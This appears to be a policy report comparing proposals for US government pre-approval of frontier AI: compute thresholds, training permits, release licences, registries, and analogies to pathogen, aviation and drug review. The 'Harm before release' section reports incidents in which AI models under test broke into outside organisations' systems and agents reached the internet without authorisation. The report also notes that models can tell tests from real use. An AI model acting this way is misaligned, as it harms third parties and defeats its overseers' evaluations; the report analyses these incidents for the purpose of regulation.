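# Proposals for domestic government pre-approval of frontier AI training and deployment

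## What pre-approval means and how risky pathogen experiments are reviewed

Government pre-approval of frontier AI means that a company may not train or release one of the most capable general-purpose AI models until a public authority agrees. Since 2023, US legislators, academics and campaign groups have drafted many versions of such a rule, as well as weaker ones that only require developers to tell the government what they are doing. Federal policy has so far relied on voluntary measures. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave officials more chances to look at advanced models early, but it does not require licensing or preclearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

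Biology has a working precedent for pre-approval. Under a 2017 framework, US health officials reviewed certain experiments with dangerous pathogens one at a time before the federal government funded them, and sometimes rejected them. Work in both biology and AI can produce something hazardous that nobody can take back, such as a virus that escapes or a model whose files anyone can download. The two fields differ in who pays for the work, which matters a good deal for anyone who wants to copy the review procedure for AI.

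### The life of a frontier model

A developer first decides how large a model to build, what data to train it on and which chips to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, estimates that the data, staff and computing power for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The training run then takes weeks or months. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and adjust the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine how it responds to an input.

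After initial training, developers refine the model by training it on chosen examples, or by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the rest. They alternate this with testing until the model meets their specification. Some tests check for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. It adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Any approval based on test results is subject to the same problems.

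AI companies often use a new model internally before outsiders can use it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes this internal use, which frequently has fewer safeguards than customers get. Staff may have a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and the model may have permission to change experimental code or launch new training runs. Because internal use produces no customer complaints or press coverage, a regulator learns of it only if the company chooses to disclose it or the law requires it to. A rule that applies only at release doesn't cover this stage, which could last a long time because a company can use its best model to build the next one without ever selling it.

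Deployment means giving anyone outside the developer access to a model. Developers usually do this through a website or a programming interface, which they can switch off. Some publish the model's weights instead and cannot recall them afterward.

The model also changes after approval. Developers retrain it on new data and connect it to new tools, without repeating the expensive first run, so the model approved in March may differ from the one on sale in September. Kwon and Casper expect the problem to be worse for internal systems, which have no product releases to serve as review points. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) concluded from such difficulties in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments would have to intervene during development, at deployment and after it.

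### The 10^26 threshold and Executive Order 14110

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers. Most US proposals do this with a compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations in training above which the rule applies. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A computer cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach it at full speed. Real training runs operate well below full speed, and at a third of full speed the same job would take about five weeks.

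The figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order defined the models of concern, "dual-use foundation models", as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). Its examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to turn this definition into technical conditions. Until the Secretary did so, reporting duties would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that later bills copied, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

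The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to require developers to report, on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
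- the results of red-team tests (structured attempts to find a system's flaws), together with any measures taken in response.

Until official testing guidance existed, the third item covered any tests the company had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and whether a model could copy itself. Separately, anyone who acquired or held a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, the figure used in the calculation above, had to report its location and total computing power.

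None of this was pre-approval, because a company that had filed its report could start training without waiting for a reply. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required developers to report every quarter on their plans for the following six months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

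Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above 10^26 operations. By that estimate, no publicly released model had crossed the general threshold while the order was in force, although the reporting duty also covered planned training.

The figure probably outlasted the order for a practical reason. A developer can work out from its plan how much computing a training run will take, but nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Compute is therefore close to the only measure available for a rule that has to apply before training.

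Training compute is still a rough proxy, and it is becoming less accurate. In May 2025, Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (with a range of about 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. An authority would have to review all of them or keep raising the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computing at the time of use, which a count of operations in the initial run doesn't capture well. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its refined descendants as one model, which a licensing authority might not want to do.

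### Approval, notification, blocking and self-certification

Proposals that people loosely call "licensing" often contain something else. A useful test is to ask what happens if the authority does nothing.

Under an approval rule, a developer has to wait for approval before going ahead. For example, the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), an outline by four US senators reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, would require a developer to undergo an evaluation and obtain a licence before releasing a frontier model. Approval can apply to a company, a single training run or a single finished model, and the consequences differ greatly.

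Under a notification rule, the developer files a notice and can proceed without waiting for approval. The same outline would apply this kind of rule to training, which comes before release. Developers would have to notify the oversight body before starting a training run, but they would not need its consent. One proposal can therefore regulate release strictly and training fairly loosely.

A power to block reverses the burden, so an activity is lawful unless an official steps in. Foreign takeovers of American companies work roughly this way. Most need no permission, but the president can prohibit one on national-security grounds after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The senators named that committee as a possible model for their oversight body. The weakness of a power to block is that the activity goes ahead if officials are slow or never learn of it.

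Under self-certification, the developer judges and declares its own compliance, so it hardly matters whether the authority responds. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, comes close to this. Large developers review their own safety frameworks every year and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper note that the law contains no mechanism for independent verification.

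### How P3CO review works

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause led to a permanent review procedure. In January 2017 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* advised federal agencies to set up reviews for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight", or P3CO. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted its own version later that year and lifted the pause on its research at the same time.

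HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) covers only enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. A potential pandemic pathogen is likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among humans and to cause serious illness or death. It counts as "enhanced" if it results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. The enhanced category excludes pathogens found in nature, however dangerous, and those that arise from disease surveillance or from making vaccines.

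A scientist first applies for a grant from a funding agency, typically the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, and expert reviewers assess the proposal's scientific merit. If the proposal passes and the agency reasonably anticipates that the work will create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, the agency must refer it to HHS. HHS considers, among other things, an analysis of the project's risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks.

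HHS then convenes a group with a wide spread of expertise. Besides scientists and biosafety specialists, the framework calls for people who know law, ethics, biodefence, public health policy and the development of vaccines and treatments. The group applies eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
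3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible alternative would answer the same question equally well with less risk.
5. The investigator and the institution have shown that they can do the work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and breaches.
6. The group expects the researchers to communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows continuing oversight and management of risk throughout the project.
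8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion makes danger a condition of funding, presumably because an experiment of this kind protects people only if something like the pathogen could cause a pandemic. A project that promises more benefit than risk can still fail the fourth criterion if a safer experiment would serve the same purpose.

The group can recommend that HHS fund the project, not fund it, or fund it on condition that the researchers modify certain experiments or take further precautions. Under the framework, the group must recommend against funding a project that fails any criterion. The funding agency considers the recommendation and makes the final decision. It writes any conditions into the grant and must ensure that the researchers follow them.

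### Four projects

The procedure was rarely used. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a public record kept by the HHS office for emergency preparedness, lists four projects. Two concerned the transmission of avian influenza and had passed scientific review in 2013, before the pause interrupted them. The funding agency referred them in 2018. The review group found both acceptable with changes, which became conditions of the grants, and funding resumed in 2019. The group received the other two projects in 2019 and 2024 and judged their work on enhanced pathogens unacceptable as proposed. The agency funded the rest of the 2019 project but none of the 2024 one.

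The group never approved a project unchanged, and it rejected the contested part of two of the four it reviewed. This shows that it could refuse proposals, but four cases are too few to judge how good its decisions were. It is also unclear why there were only four. The narrow definition may fully explain the number, but the group also relied on the funding agency to recognise and refer risky proposals, and a list of referrals does not include any that the agency missed. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the refusals either, because the government does not publish proposals it declines to fund.

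A refusal under P3CO withholds federal money but leaves the experiment legal. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that privately funded research generally falls outside federal policy, apart from rules on the possession, use and transfer of listed agents and toxins. For university virologists who depend on federal grants, losing the grant usually ends the project. Companies that train frontier models spend their own and their investors' money, so the same procedure would not constrain them unless a statute made it illegal to proceed without approval.

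The rules for biology have since changed. An executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced the 2017 White House guidance and a broader 2024 policy. It bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and requires a single independent body to review possible cases. The deadline for setting up that body was 18 October 2026, and the policy's last deadline is 16 January 2027. The suspension continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is in place. ASPR has announced that a federally funded research centre will administer the body, with details to follow.

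### Five questions for any proposal

The 2017 P3CO procedure remains the clearest model of experiment-level review, in which outside reviewers assess the plan for a single proposed experiment before it begins. Five questions distinguish this kind of review from looser oversight, and for P3CO the answer to each is yes.

1. *Does the review come before the activity starts?* For AI the answer depends on the activity. A licence to release a model comes before deployment, but after training and perhaps after months of internal use.
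2. *Does it look at one particular project?* A licence that lets a company build whatever it likes does not count, even if the company had to work hard to get it.
3. *Does someone other than the developer decide?* Outside testers who hand their findings to the developer and leave the choice there have not decided anything.
4. *Can the decision be no?* A duty to notify fails here, however detailed the notice. A power to block passes, provided that officials learn of the activity in time to use it.
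5. *Does the reviewer weigh benefits against risks?* Checking that safeguards are adequate is a different exercise. A reviewer who weighs the two may allow a risky project because a great deal depends on it, or stop a much safer one that would teach nobody anything.

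## Approving the developer, the training run or the finished model

A government that wants to approve frontier AI in advance can license the company, as it licenses a bank, permit a particular training run, as aviation officials permit test flights of an experimental aircraft, or license a finished model for release, as it approves a drug for sale. Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for development and for deployment, and noted that either could apply to the activity or to the company behind it. The choice determines how much a reviewer can know when deciding, and how much money the company has already spent by then.

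### What each application would contain

A company applying for a developer licence submits evidence about itself. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a developer should have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new run. Inspectors can check most of this directly, because the security team and the procedures already exist. They could also ask how the company uses its models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposed that developers report which tasks their internal models perform, how long the models work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

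Reviewing a developer gives officials little information about its next model. A company with an excellent record can still start a reckless project, and a licence with no further conditions would allow it. Refusing or withdrawing a licence shuts the company out of the whole business, so officials would probably hesitate to do so over one bad plan. Some companies may also never apply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the most advanced chips conditional on joining the scheme. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, contains a similar but much weaker requirement. Kwon and Casper explain that large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. The filing identifies the companies but doesn't reveal which models they use internally.

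An application for a training permit would set out the planned amount of computing, the data and methods, the abilities the developer expects, the protection of the weights and the testing schedule. The reviewer can study this plan and the developer's earlier models, but not the new model, because it does not exist yet. Even the computing figure may be hard to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the US, EU and UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

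A company refused a permit at this stage loses comparatively little (its planning work, some time and perhaps the cost of idle chips), and it can return with a safer plan. The permit does little about misuse by customers or changes to the model after training. It also misses runs below the compute threshold. A developer can stay below the threshold by refining a small model or using more computing when the model is in use. It can also reuse parts of existing models or expand one, according to work by Pistillo and Villalobos cited in *Beyond Training* (2026).

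A release licence gives the reviewer the most to examine, since the company can hand over the model, its test results and the proposed safeguards. The reviewer can also approve a model with conditions. Anderljung and colleagues sketched a scale on which a model with no severe risks faces no special restrictions and one with inconclusive results is monitored more closely for perhaps twelve months. If a model has some dangerous uses, the developer might have to check customers' identities and restrict retraining. If nobody can reduce a model's severe risks with enough confidence, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it.

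By the time a regulator reviews a finished model, the company has already paid for the training, so a refusal is expensive, which puts more pressure on the reviewer to approve. The company also keeps the model and, unless the law provides otherwise, can go on using it internally even if the authority considers it too dangerous to sell.

### One company, three models

Suppose a company trains three models in a year, each costing $300 million and exceeding the 10^26 threshold. It uses a research model internally for eight months and never sells it. It offers a commercial model through a paid service, and it publishes the weights of an open model. The table shows when the company needs permission under the simplest version of each scheme, with no extra conditions.

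| Step | Developer licence | Training permit | Release licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Becoming a frontier developer | Permission needed | None | None |
| Starting the three training runs | No further permission | Permission for each run | None |
| Using the research model internally | No further permission | No further permission | None |
| Selling access to the commercial model | No further permission | No further permission | Permission needed |
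| Publishing the open model's weights | No further permission | No further permission | Permission needed |
| Retraining the commercial model and selling the new version | No further permission | Depends on what counts as a new run | Depends on what counts as a new model |

None of the three approaches requires separate permission for the eight months of internal use. A legislature could cover those months by attaching conditions to the developer licence or the training permit. It could also require permission for internal use, but would then have to define when that use begins. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can pass gradually from experiment to everyday reliance, with no identifiable moment of deployment. The California and New York laws both refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

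The authority has very different powers after the two releases, although they look alike in the table. If the commercial model turns out to be dangerous, the authority can withdraw the licence and the company can switch the service off. Withdrawing the open model's licence would not recall the copies already downloaded, so the original decision has to allow for everything that later users might do, including removing the safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues suggested repeating a lighter risk assessment on deployed models, for example every three months. That works well for the commercial model, but with the open one the authority might only learn what it had got wrong in the original decision.

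Refusal also costs the company less before training than at release. If the authority turns down the open model before training, the company keeps most of its $300 million. By release, the company has spent the money, though it might recover some by offering the same model through its paid service.

### Judging a model that does not exist yet

The main objection to training permits is that nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. Developers can predict one thing rather well, which is the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text or other data. In a simple scaling law,

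*L = E + aC^(−b)*

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the number of operations in training, and *E* is a floor that more computing cannot remove. A developer estimates *a*, *b* and *E* from smaller runs, say at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations, and extends the curve to 10^26. If *b* is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%.

A licensing authority, however, cares about abilities such as designing a pathogen, which cannot be predicted simply from the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this kind of extrapolation fails for individual capabilities because of sudden transitions during training. Anderljung and colleagues listed skills that had appeared abruptly as models grew, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, but acknowledged that researchers disputed how to interpret such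 jumps.

Part of the dispute is about scoring. If a task has ten steps and any mistake means failure, a model that is 80% reliable at each step completes the task about 11% of the time, and one that is 95% reliable completes it about 60% of the time. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden new ability when only the whole task is scored. If dangerous abilities develop this way, an authority could require developers to measure reliability at each step and calculate the success rate for the whole task. But if they depend on an abrupt change inside the network, tests on small models may not predict them at all. It would be hard to know which of these applies to a danger that no model has yet displayed.

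Supporters of training permits have three replies. One is to forecast a model's abilities from smaller models and accept some error. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy on particular tasks often follows a simple curve under controlled conditions. But later refinement also changes performance, so a useful forecast would have to cover refinement methods, which the developer may not have chosen when it applies for a permit.

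Another reply is to approve the run in stages. The authority might allow training up to 10^25 operations, then require tests on a saved copy of the model (a "checkpoint") before deciding whether to allow the rest. Developers already save checkpoints to monitor training, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring assessments partway through. They also suggested limiting how much more computing a model may use than its predecessors, which would make any surprises smaller.

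Recent experiments offer some support for staging. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested a method for predicting, during training, when an ability will appear. The researchers fixed their forecasting rule in advance and applied it to ten new runs with an unfamiliar configuration. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten. The method also raised no false alarms in another 18 runs designed so that the ability could never develop.

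These are good results from small samples. If the runs were independent, then at 95% confidence the true success rate could be as low as 74% despite ten successes out of ten, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15% despite no false alarms in 18 runs. The researchers also knew which ability they were looking for, which a licensing authority often would not. Because the method uses data from the run in progress, it can help decide whether training should continue but not whether it should start.

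Attaching security and safeguard conditions to a training permit is the reply that depends least on prediction. Experimental aircraft in the US need a special certificate and fly under restrictions because their designs are unproven. A training permit could likewise require the developer to guard the weights, isolate the computers on which the model acts, watch for unexpected behaviour and keep staff on hand who can stop the run. These conditions would apply whatever the model turned out to be able to do. However, developers would pay for heavy precautions on many runs that prove harmless. The authority would also still need to do some forecasting to decide how capable a model to prepare for.

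### Harm before release

A release licence avoids most of this guesswork, but it may come too late. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that thieves could take a model before deployment, and that a company might sell what a model produces without ever releasing the model widely. In 2026 several companies disclosed that models under test had entered real outside systems, which is another kind of early harm.

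On 21 July OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the incident mainly to a research model it had never intended to release. The trouble had started in May, well before the test, when AI agents in training runs began to communicate with one another and reach the internet without authorisation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

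The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. One of the models was again an internal research model. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, without causing damage (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026).

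A release licence could not have prevented the incidents involving the two research models, because their developers had no plans to release them and so would never have applied for one. Testing for a release licence could create the same danger, because developers often switch off a model's usual safeguards during such tests to measure its underlying abilities. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour it found. Moving the tests to an outside body does not remove the problem. OpenAI also disclosed incidents during evaluations by outside partners, including the UK AI Security Institute, so a government laboratory that tested models for a licence would need strong containment of its own.

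The incidents are better evidence of when such harm can occur than of how bad it could become. The companies explained them differently. Google did not regard its case as misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intended. Anthropic at first mainly blamed a testing environment mistakenly connected to the internet, but in September it judged its models' conduct misaligned. OpenAI described its models' actions as misaligned from the start of its August account and called the incident a "warning shot".

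It is less clear that a training permit would have helped. OpenAI thought its test environment was isolated and would presumably have said so in its application. An inspector who tried to break out of the environment might have found the weaknesses, but a reviewer reading a plan probably would not have. A permit that covered only the training run would not have applied to the later tests.

### Regulating the company instead

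Some of these problems look easier to solve if the law covers everything a large developer does. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a company's characteristics should determine whether frontier AI rules apply to it. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. This test only determines who is covered. A covered company might need a licence or might only have to publish information, and Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on which.

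The argument begins with the weaknesses of compute thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Operations are also awkward to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether computing should count twice when a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, and whether the total should include the computing that produced artificial training data. They also ask whether, if a covered model discovers a more efficient design, a small model built to that design should be covered too. They argue that a statute would have to answer these questions clearly while the technology keeps changing, though they do not claim that the questions are unanswerable.

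Ball and Ramakrishnan think that regulating dangerous abilities directly would give companies a reason not to look for them. They add that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training, when there may not even be a definite answer about some of them.

Their other main argument is that many risks do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker one that has it. An authority that reviewed the two separately might approve both and miss the risk of using them together. They compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

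For the company with three models, this approach would bring the training runs, internal use and test environments under one set of rules. Officials would not have to decide whether the retrained commercial model was a new one. However, the spending test could treat similar developers differently. The company's three training runs, at $300 million each, total $900 million, just under the sample threshold. Other research costs would probably take the company over it, but a rival that built equally capable models for $900 million in total would not be covered.

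A company might also split itself up to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be fairly obvious among so few firms. They are much less confident about dangerous models behind the frontier. If cheap models could help people make biological weapons, a spending threshold would miss many of the developers of such models. Strict controls on possessing or using these models might then be necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to the wider question, but favour heavy investment in making infrastructure more resilient.

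They also leave open what covered companies should have to do, partly because they may disagree with each other about it. The requirements they consider range from disclosure to the kind of oversight that nuclear plants face, with an operating licence for each site and continuous inspection. A legislature that adopted the spending test would still have to decide whether a covered company needs approval before it trains or releases a model.

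## Academic designs for licensing and registering frontier developers

In July 2023, two groups of scholars published plans for government supervision of frontier developers. One plan led up to licensing, and the other started with a register. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield contributed to both. Later academic designs mostly address questions these two left open, chiefly what a developer would have to prove and who would judge the proof.

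### Why the first licensing proposal was conditional

Anderljung and colleagues described a system in three parts. Experts from companies, universities and civil society would write safety standards, and developers would disclose enough about their work for a regulator to follow it. The third part was enforcement, for which licensing was the strictest of several options. A milder option would let an authority respond to a breach by naming the company, fining it or shutting it out of the market.

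To get a licence to deploy a model, a developer would have to show that it met the standards, and it would have to keep meeting them to retain the licence. The proposal pointed to the Federal Select Agent Program for a possible licence to develop models. Under that program, US laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, assess security risks and admit inspectors. Unlike P3CO review, these duties also bind privately funded laboratories.

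They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and that the models of 2023 had not reached that point. They also doubted that governments were ready. Nobody had a comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities, and a licence would mean little without a written standard. Early rules might become fixed before anyone understood the technology, and might burden research on making AI reliable. A regulator without its own experts would depend on the companies it supervised. Several of the writers worked for such companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they acknowledged that rules informed by industry expertise could favour industry.

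They did not set the level of danger at which licensing should begin, but they gave examples. An assistant that could help create vaccines would pose some severe risks if, without safeguards, it could also predict which pathogens would evade those vaccines. One that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture would be too dangerous to deploy. They would measure the danger against what people could already do without the model.

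### A register before a licence

Governments that know too little to write standards could start by collecting information. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a register for models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would not hand over the model or data files. An office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register.

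Developers would not have to pass any test to register, but they would report which safety tests they had run and what they knew about the risks. Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the registration threshold marks the limit of the government's knowledge, which may not be where the danger begins.

Customers would do much of the enforcement. It would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model or to use its services, and commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new hire may legally work. Software might repeat the check each time a customer sent the model a request. The government could then halt a model quickly by suspending its registration, for example after one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that others had not yet tested for.

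In practice this is a notification requirement with a power to block added later, and it does nothing before training. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, who developed the idea in a longer report with Hadfield, propose that developers report before public deployment. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for internal use should have to check the register. Suspension, like the withdrawal of a release licence, would do little about weights already published.

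In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) treat licensing as permission that follows serious official review, and registration as closer to a formality. But they note that some schemes called registration are licensing in practice. US officials, for example, register a pesticide only after comparing its costs and benefits in detail. An AI register could likewise become a licensing scheme if officials gained the power to withhold registration. They also warn that registration criteria may not track risk and that a register would face problems of volume and evasion. Cuéllar, who had proposed the register in 2023, co-wrote this more sceptical article.

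### Approval gates borrowed from aviation

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a full licensing procedure based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would have to approve each move from one phase to the next.

1. *Ideation.* The developer discusses its plans with the regulator and reports how much computing it intends to use. A project below 10^26 operations normally leaves the process here.
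2. *Before training.* The developer applies for a Training Authorization. It describes the model, the data, the training timeline, the safety measures and the security of its data centres, and forecasts the model's performance at successive checkpoints.
3. *Training.* The regulator inspects the run and compares results with the forecasts. Meanwhile the two sides agree on a "certification basis", which lists what the finished model must satisfy, and on the tests that will show whether it does.
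4. *Compliance.* The developer runs the tests and argues that the results meet each requirement. The regulator checks the evidence and decides whether to allow deployment.
5. *After deployment.* The developer repeats tests and reports incidents, and the regulator can inspect, fine, suspend or revoke.

A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials would make the main decisions. It would have full access to the trained model and would repeat a sample of the developer's experiments, preferably without announcing in advance which ones. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could supply more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask to deploy it more narrowly. The final approval would specify the permitted uses, and any other deployment would be illegal.

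The forecasts let the board intervene during training. If a developer predicts a score of 60 to 70% on a test at the halfway point and the model scores 80%, the developer must revise its later forecasts. If the revised forecasts predict a much more capable model, the developer must also strengthen its security, and the board may stop the run. Salvador's extreme case is a model that matches the best existing systems after a third of its training. Developers would have little reason to exaggerate, because a high forecast would commit them to costly precautions. However, the scheme depends on the quality of the tests, and a score on a general benchmark may be a poor measure of a particular dangerous ability.

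Internal use counts as deployment and has its own requirements, which closes a gap in simpler release licences. Salvador still lists secret internal deployment among the main enforcement problems. Inspectors would have to discover it at a company that already had the finished model on its computers.

The certification basis is the harder problem. Aviation rules are very specific. For example, after a twin-engine airliner climbs to 400 feet on take-off, its available gradient of climb must be at least 1.2%, and its emergency lights must work for ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. Salvador wants AI requirements to be specific, testable and comprehensive, but does not list them, and suggests that early versions might rely more on broad principles. The most detailed part of the procedure therefore still depends on the standards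 that Anderljung and colleagues found missing a year earlier.

### A small model and a very large one

Most of these designs are tiered, with the heaviest duties falling on a few models. Under Salvador's scheme, a developer planning a small model that uses 2 × 10^25 operations would report that figure to the regulator, which would normally take no further action. The developer could train the model, sell it or publish its weights without approval. The regulator might make an exception for an unusual design or for a model only slightly below the threshold.

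The large model's developer waits for authorisation, trains under inspection, negotiates the certification basis and submits the finished model for testing. Anderljung and colleagues would then set deployment restrictions on a scale based on the test results, which is a second kind of tier. A pure compute threshold could put a harmless large model through this whole process and leave a dangerous small one unexamined.

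This becomes more likely with time. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every year, after three years 2 × 10^25 operations achieve what 1.6 × 10^26 did at the start. A new small model would then be more capable than some models that originally needed approval. The halving rate is illustrative, but Salvador cites a real case in which a model from late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021 on a common test of knowledge, with a fortieth of its parameters.

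Anderljung and colleagues suggested using a formula to lower the threshold as methods improve. In this example, it would fall to 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, and the small model would need approval. They also worried that someone might take a published model that was below the threshold and train it past the threshold. One remedy was light requirements for publishing models within a factor of 10 or 100 of the threshold, which would apply to the small model from the beginning.

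Each of these fixes increases the number of applicants. Salvador argued in 2024 that approval was practical partly because so few models would need it, and at the time no existing model met the threshold. That argument is weaker if the number of models above the threshold grows as fast as Epoch AI projected.

### What drug approval has that frontier AI lacks

Many supporters of licensing have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind. A company tests a compound in the laboratory, then in several phases of clinical trials that the agency supervises. It submits all the results, and FDA experts take six to ten months to decide whether the company may sell the drug. The agency acquired these powers gradually. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety. Salvador notes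 that the agency then had only 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress lengthened the period to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness.

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop drew on this system in *Safe Before Sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They proposed an approval process for foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks) in which developers would have to prove their models were safe. According to Salvador, the features they emphasised included the FDA's freedom to inspect a company's data and systems, its review of new safety evidence every six to twelve months, and a central registry of incidents.

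Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a licence that depends at least partly on the results. The two elements support each other. Companies pay for large trials because the FDA can keep a drug off the market, and doctors can rely on the agency's approval because it is based on trials. Carpenter and Ezell concluded that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

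The regulated product is hard to define. A drug is a particular compound at a stated dose for a stated condition, while a model keeps changing after approval. One company may also train a model, a second may adapt it and a third may sell the result. These are serious drafting problems, but a statute could partly solve them, for example by requiring anyone who makes a substantial change to apply again.

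Another difficulty is that harm from AI may spread from person to person. An unsafe drug mainly injures people who take it, so withdrawing it stops most of the damage. A pathogen designed with a model's help could infect people who never used the model, and withdrawing the model would not stop the outbreak.

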